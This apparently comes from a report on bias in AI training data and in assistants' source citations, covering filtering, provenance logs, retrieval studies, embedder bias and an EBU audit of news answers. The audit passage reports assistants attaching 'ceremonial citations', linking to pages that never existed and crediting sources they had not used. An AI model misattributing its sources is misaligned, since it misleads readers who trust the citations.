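The model's developers did not measure whether the filter worked. They ran no political bias tests and warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. They explain that most bias tests exist only in English and that none of those they reviewed covers Latvian, Lithuanian or Estonian. Translating an American test about racial stereotypes would not reveal much about prejudice in Latvia.

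That is a good reason not to rely on American tests of stereotypes, but it doesn't rule out a direct test for propaganda. The developers could have asked the model the same questions about the war in Russian and Latvian and had people compare the answers, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese and English. To measure the filter's effect, they would also need a model trained without it. They could further train two copies of a small model, one on the filtered Russian text and one on the unfiltered text. This would take far fewer resources than repeating the whole project, though the result might not hold for the large model.

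### What no one recorded

Provenance records are limited because they describe only what a dataset contains. *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) discusses the same problem in drug discovery. Programs that predict the safety of new drugs are trained on compounds that companies tested. Chemists rejected many others as too dangerous to try, so nobody knows exactly what those would have done. When an AI system proposes compounds similar to the rejected ones, a safety program has little evidence for judging them.

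Statisticians often correct for missing records by weighting those that remain. A record that had a 10% chance of surviving counts ten times. In the earlier example of an invented country, censors left online 600 posts that favoured the government but only 40 of the 400 that criticised it. A developer who knew that 10% of critical posts had survived could count each of the 40 ten times, which would restore the true balance of 600 favourable posts to 400 critical ones.

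This works only if the surviving posts resemble the deleted ones, but censors probably leave the mildest criticism online. Dunn and Beltran also write that "reweighting cannot recover what was never measured", so if censors had deleted all 400 posts, the developer would have nothing to weight.

One proposal is to keep a record of exclusions that lists what people left out, when and why. It would distinguish compounds that chemists rejected as dangerous from those they failed to make, and tests that were never run from those whose results are secret. AI developers could do the same for their filters by logging which rule removed each document. Someone could then discover that a blocklist had removed mostly pages in African American English, even if the developer no longer had the pages.

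A log of this kind would still not include people who never published anything or posts that a censor deleted before the crawler arrived.

### Trade secrets and private data

Companies have reasons to keep their training data secret. A competitor could copy a good mix of sources, and copyright holders could use a list of sources in court. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. They doubt that market forces alone will make companies more open about many of the subjects they now keep secret.

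Much of the information a bias audit needs is less sensitive than the full list of sources. A company could let an independent auditor examine the data under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the totals, such as the share of women in pictures of each occupation. Competitors would learn little from them, but the public would have to trust the auditor, and other researchers couldn't check the work.

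Privacy is a harder problem, because good tools for identifying training data can also help attackers. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for a dataset's owner to find out whether someone trained a model on it without permission. The owner has the model generate text and measures how closely the text's meaning and word choice resemble the dataset's. In one example, a model trained on doctor-patient conversations kept using their distinctive vocabulary even after the trainer had paraphrased the conversations.

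Huang, Wu and colleagues warn that the same traces could be used to extract private data or infer the general make-up of a dataset. A bias auditor may want to know that make-up, such as the share of patients from a minority. The share reveals almost nothing about any one person in a dataset of millions, but in a small clinic's records it could reveal that a particular patient belongs to the minority. An auditor may therefore have to withhold the figures for the smallest groups.

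### Choosing what to correct towards

An accurate record also does not change societal bias, and someone still has to choose a target for the mix of faces in the data. Boyd's participants had looked at the same photographs for the same project but suggested very different targets. Four wanted the faces to match the shops' location or customers, four wanted equal numbers from each group, and two wanted to match the population of the United States. Two wanted whatever mix would make the software similarly accurate for every group. Some suggested more than one target.

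They also disagreed about how to achieve this. Eight mentioned collecting more pictures, while others would have given more weight to some of the pictures they already had. Two considered darkening the skin of light-skinned people in the photographs, but one of them then decided that this was probably a bad idea because facial features differ too.

One participant suggested matching the faces to the population of criminals. Figures on that population depend on whom the police arrest, so this correction would have made the photographs reflect any bias in policing.

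## Whether citing sources reduces bias

A developer can also have the system cite the sources for each output, without changing the training data. If readers see that an answer about a country's election draws on three articles from that country's state news agency, they can discount the answer even if they know nothing about the model's training.

People use the idea of source referencing for three different practices:

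- answering from documents that the system fetches for the question (retrieval)
- attaching citations to an answer, usually as links
- stating the statistics behind a chosen depiction, such as the workforce figures that decided how many women appear in a set of pictures

A system can do any one of these without the others. A chatbot can use a document without linking to it, or write an answer from memory and then attach a link that looks suitable.

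A citation identifies the source that supposedly supports an answer, but training still affects how the system produced that answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a government treats its critics fairly. The model often writes the search query. A search program, also trained on text, ranks the documents. The model then selects facts from them and words the answer. Bias can enter at each of these steps, even when the cited sources look reputable.

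### Retrieval and stereotypes

In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) tested how models respond when the retrieved documents contain stereotypes. They collected 64,142 sentences from nine datasets, in pairs such as "women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. They gave 16 models ten of these sentences along with each question from BBQ, a standard test of bias. In one question, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the model has to say which was the secretary. The text doesn't reveal this, so the right answer is "unknown".

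The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that reverse the stereotype. A model that gives 16 stereotyped answers, 4 reversed ones and 80 answers of "unknown" scores 12. The table shows how four of the models scored on questions about gender.

| Model | No retrieval | Stereotyped sentences | Both kinds | Reversed stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
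| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |

Stereotyped sentences in the documents raised the bias scores of all 16 models, including those that showed almost no bias on their own. Reversed stereotypes raised three models' scores, including o4-mini's, although Zhang and colleagues write that they lowered every model's score. The documents had much less effect when the question contained enough information to answer it.

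This is a stress test, because few real searches return ten sentences about bad drivers. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, used more ordinary text and got the opposite result. They gave Llama 3 8B five 250-word passages from either Wikipedia or C4, the web corpus that Dodge and colleagues audited. The model's combined bias score on three stereotype tests fell from 2.72 without retrieval to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with C4. Scores fell for nine of the ten kinds of bias, but socioeconomic bias rose from 2.07 to about 2.5.

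Parihar and Cheng think that varied passages counteract stereotypes. Alternatively, any extra text may make a model less likely to give its usual answer. A comparison with irrelevant passages would help settle this.

The benefit disappeared when the model was told to reason step by step before answering. Its score was then 2.77 without retrieval and about 3.5 with it. Each test ran only once, so small differences could be chance, but this one is fairly large. The result matters for current products because many chatbots now reason before they answer. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) suggests that model size may matter too, and proposes filtering biased documents after retrieval to help small models.

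Together, the experiments suggest that retrieval can push answers towards the content of the documents, especially when the question leaves room for guessing. An operator should therefore audit a search index much as a developer audits a training dataset. The index is easier to correct, because the operator can remove a bad source the same day without retraining the model.

### Bias in the search program

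Many search programs use an embedder, a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The program converts the question in the same way and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's.

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, studied how bias in an embedder combines with bias in a language model. They used questions with many correct answers, such as one asking for a famous athlete who broke multiple records. Every answer can be accurate while the answers together favour men. Their score is the share of answers about women minus the share about men, so it runs from −1 to 1.

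Llama 3.1 405B scored −0.57 on its own, which means about 22% of its answers named women if every answer named either a man or a woman. The documents that the embedder ranked first scored −0.25. The two combined scored −0.64, so the output was slightly more skewed than the model's own answers, even though the embedder was less skewed than the model.

They then trained 120 versions of the embedder to favour women or conservative views by different amounts, and connected 40 of them to six language models. The results roughly followed a straight line:

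system's score = *s* × (embedder's score) + (model's own score) + noise

Here *s* measures how strongly the language model follows the documents. With Llama 405B, the system's score reached zero when the embedder's score was 0.32, which means that about 66% of the documents it returned were about women. A line through this point and the original result gives a system score of −0.36 for an embedder that returns documents about men and women equally often, so only about 32% of the answers would name a woman.

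Kim and colleagues therefore recommend an embedder with the opposite bias to the rest of the system. Theirs has only 109 million parameters, so training it takes far less computation than retraining a model with 405 billion. But the right correction depends on the model. For political questions, the embedder needed a bias score of 0.04 with Llama 405B and 0.53 with Mistral, where positive scores are conservative. Some other models were influenced so little by the documents that changing the embedder could not remove the skew. Someone must also choose a target, which here was an even split. A reader who sees only the links would not know that the search had been adjusted.

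The results also depend on how people phrase their questions. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested five embedders and a keyword search on about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles. They wrote 3,723 pairs of questions, each pair about the same aspect of the same story. In one pair, the questions are whether a minimum wage of $10.10 is a fair way to reduce inequality and whether it would unfairly distribute job losses.

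All six search programs tended to return articles that shared the question's political leaning, and they did the same with 2,552 real questions from Reddit. This can be helpful, since someone who asks about job losses presumably wants to read about job losses. But two people with opposite views can each receive a well-cited answer that supports what they already thought, and neither will see what the other was shown.

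The same researchers found unequal treatment in health searches. They used programs to add features of African American English to 4,999 questions that patients had asked doctors online. All six search programs ranked the doctor's reply lower, on average, for the rewritten questions. The search programs also did worse on 647 questions that a classifier identified as written by patients in the dialect, though Deas and colleagues had found classifiers of this kind unreliable. A language model that answers from worse documents may give worse advice even if it treats all patients alike.

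### How models use sources that disagree

An operator could deal with one-sided searches by always supplying articles from several sides. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,907 questions about American politics. For each question, they gave the models one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article about the same story.

The study looked for a kind of slant that fact-checking misses, where a writer's choice to include or emphasise a true fact can sway readers. To find such facts, the researchers had a model answer each question from one article at a time, split the answers into single facts and removed those that several articles shared. A program then classified the remaining facts as slanted or not. Its labels agreed only moderately with those of human judges, who also often disagreed with one another.

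Supplying all three articles did not remove the slant. Llama 2 7B, whose answers had the lowest proportion of slanted facts, still repeated 55.2% of the slanted facts from the left-leaning articles, 56.5% from the centrist ones and 59.6% from the right-leaning ones.

Lai and colleagues conclude that models amplify right-leaning slant more than centrist slant, but the evidence is weak. The gap was between 0.9 and 3.1 percentage points in the four models they compared, which was within the margin of error for each model. In a smaller sample they used for further tests, the direction of the gap varied. A safer reading is that slanted facts from every side get through at similar rates.

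One method of training Llama 2 to avoid slant cut the proportion of slanted facts in its answers from 7.9% to 2.6%, but it also nearly halved the share of neutral facts that the answers covered, from 44.7% to 22.8%. The model also repeated a larger share of the slanted facts from each side. These results are hard to reconcile, because answers with more of the slanted facts and fewer of the neutral ones should normally have a higher proportion of slant.

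A model might also react to the name of a source. This experiment can't show whether it does, because articles with different political labels also differed in content. To test this directly, researchers could give a model the same article twice, attributed to two different outlets, and compare the answers. Any consistent difference would come from the outlet's name, as in the résumé test where only the applicant's name changed.

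It is reasonable for a model to give some weight to a source's name, since a central bank is a better source on its own interest rate than an anonymous forum. This sensitivity becomes a bias if the model discounts a sound argument because of its author's nationality. A developer could hide the names while the model writes and add them to the citations afterwards, but the model would then lose information about which sources to trust.

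### Whether citations support the answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to audit AI assistants' citations. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers that the free versions of four assistants gave to news questions in May and June 2025. A significant sourcing problem could mean that the answer had no sources, or that the source did not support the claim.

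| Assistant | Significant sourcing problem, % | Significant problem of any kind, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72 | 76 |
| ChatGPT | 24 | 36 |
| Copilot | 15 | 37 |
| Perplexity | 15 | 30 |
| All four | 31 | 45 |

Some links in AI answers led to pages that had never existed. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three of them. The other six included a 2012 article about mumps. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations" because they make an answer look well researched without supporting it.

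A genuine link can also lead to a poor source. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and the Russian embassy in Ireland. RTBF's evaluator pointed out that these sources leave out the constitutional changes that allowed Putin to stay in office. Even if every date in such an answer were correct, the account would still be slanted. Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they supplied models with state media.

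The choice of sources may also depend on who allows their use. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were Wikipedia pages. The EBU suggests this may be because Canadian media companies, including Radio-Canada's parent, are suing OpenAI over copyright.

The audit has two important limits. First, every question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led Gemini to credit broadcasters whose pages it had not used. Gemini did this, or made other source claims that nobody could verify, in 54% of its answers. The instruction also means the audit can't show which outlets the assistants would normally choose, or whether those outlets lean left or right. Second, the evaluators worked for the broadcasters whose reporting was at stake, so they may have judged some errors harshly.

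Assistants have changed since then. The share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in its part of this study. But another audit, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, which checking each link would not reveal.

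Citations can still expose a bad source. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports a problem that anyone could see from the citations. If the chatbots had repeated the propaganda from their training data, outsiders would have found it much harder to trace.

### Whether readers open the links

Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey that linked people's trust in AI answers to the news brands those answers cite.

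If both findings hold, a respected source's name can make an answer more convincing to people who never open the link. Suppose a chatbot attributes a slanted claim to a well-known newspaper that never made it. If a quarter of readers open the link and half of those notice the mismatch, seven in eight readers will miss it, and some of them will trust the claim more because of the newspaper's name.

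The evidence for this is thin. Both articles are comment pieces in *Press Gazette*, a trade publication for journalists, and news publishers benefit from the idea that AI companies need their brands. What people say about clicking may also differ from what they do. A better experiment would show people the same slanted answer with no links, supporting links or irrelevant links, then record what they click and what they believe.

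The number of people affected is growing. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news. Citations are still useful even though few readers click them, because one journalist who opens a link can expose a false claim for everyone.

### Citing the statistics behind a picture

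A system that generates pictures of engineers can state which figures determined the mix of people it shows, even though it has no document to cite for each picture. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that does this without retraining the image generator.

A user types a prompt such as "a full-color headshot of a doctor" and chooses a target, which can be an equal split, real-world statistics or any other mix. If the user chooses statistics, GPT-4o generates the proportions, a list of sources and a confidence score from 0 to 1. In one example, it generated 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence score of 0.82. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures in the same proportions. In this example, about ten out of 50 pictures would use the prompt "a doctor who is Asian".

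To check the result, a program sorts the faces by skin tone. If *p* is a group's share of the pictures and *q* is its target share, the gap is the sum of (*p* − *q*)² over all groups. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones.

In one test with high-status jobs, 48.2% of the faces had light skin, 25.6% medium and 26.2% dark. Compared with a target of one third each, the gap is

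(0.482 − 0.333)² + (0.256 − 0.333)² + (0.262 − 0.333)² = 0.022 + 0.006 + 0.005 = 0.033

For the same jobs, the average gap was 0.179 with ordinary prompts and 0.023 when the system aimed for an equal split of groups. The next table shows the averages for all 30 jobs, with the same target.

| Image generator | Ordinary prompts | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 (based on Stable Diffusion) | 0.129 | 0.030 |
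| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

The system therefore brought all four generators closer to an equal split. Measuring the result was worthwhile because two other methods that Nizam and Davis tested on Realistic Vision made the gap larger than ordinary prompts did. Both methods produced mostly dark-skinned people, apparently because the generator reacts more strongly to the words "dark skin" than to "light skin".

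These numbers don't show that the pictures matched any cited statistics. The statistics count people by race or ethnicity, while the program measures skin tone, and neither converts reliably into the other. The main experiments also never used the cited proportions alone. They used an equal split, a half-and-half blend of that split with the cited proportions, and a deliberately extreme mix. In the doctor example, the blend would raise the share of Black doctors from 5.8% to 15.4%.

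Nizam and Davis also do not report checking whether the sources exist or contain the numbers that GPT-4o gave. The system records the sources so that someone else can check them, and the researchers warn that the targets may be wrong. The confidence rating cannot replace that check, because GPT-4o produces both the rating and the statistic, and it answered many of Huang and colleagues' factual questions about race incorrectly. A person would need to open each source and compare its figure, country and year with what the model reported.

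A correct figure may also be the wrong target. For "a person suspected of a crime", the researchers chose an equal split of skin tones over American arrest records, because those records reflect policing. That choice seems sensible, but it was their own judgment, and they could not have taken it from a source.

### Which kinds of bias source referencing can reduce

Citing sources is most useful against data bias. If a model learned about a small country mainly from its state media, retrieval can add reports by independent journalists and exiles without retraining. This works only if the index contains such reports and the search finds them. If the index holds the same state media instead, the answers will repeat the data bias even though they cite sources.

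Citing sources is less dependable against amplification. A document that answers the question can override a model's biased tendency, as the clearer BBQ questions suggest. For images, a stated target lets people check the output. If a system cites a source saying that 30% of a workforce are women, but only 12% of the workers it draws are women, anyone can see the error. The developer still has to change the prompts or the model to fix it.

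Citations help with trainer bias mainly by letting readers compare an answer with its sources. If three cited reports describe mass arrests and the chatbot mentions "some concerns about civil liberties", the softer wording did not come from those reports. The citations don't show whether it came from raters, example answers or a system prompt. They also don't show which documents the model didn't use, so readers could miss the effect of an instruction to avoid certain newspapers.

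Citing sources does not reduce societal bias, because an accurate source records the inequality that exists. But it can show where someone made a choice. For example, a careers website could print under its illustrations that women are 30% of engineers in the country and that it chose to show 50%. Readers could then check the 30% figure and debate whether the site should have shown 50%.
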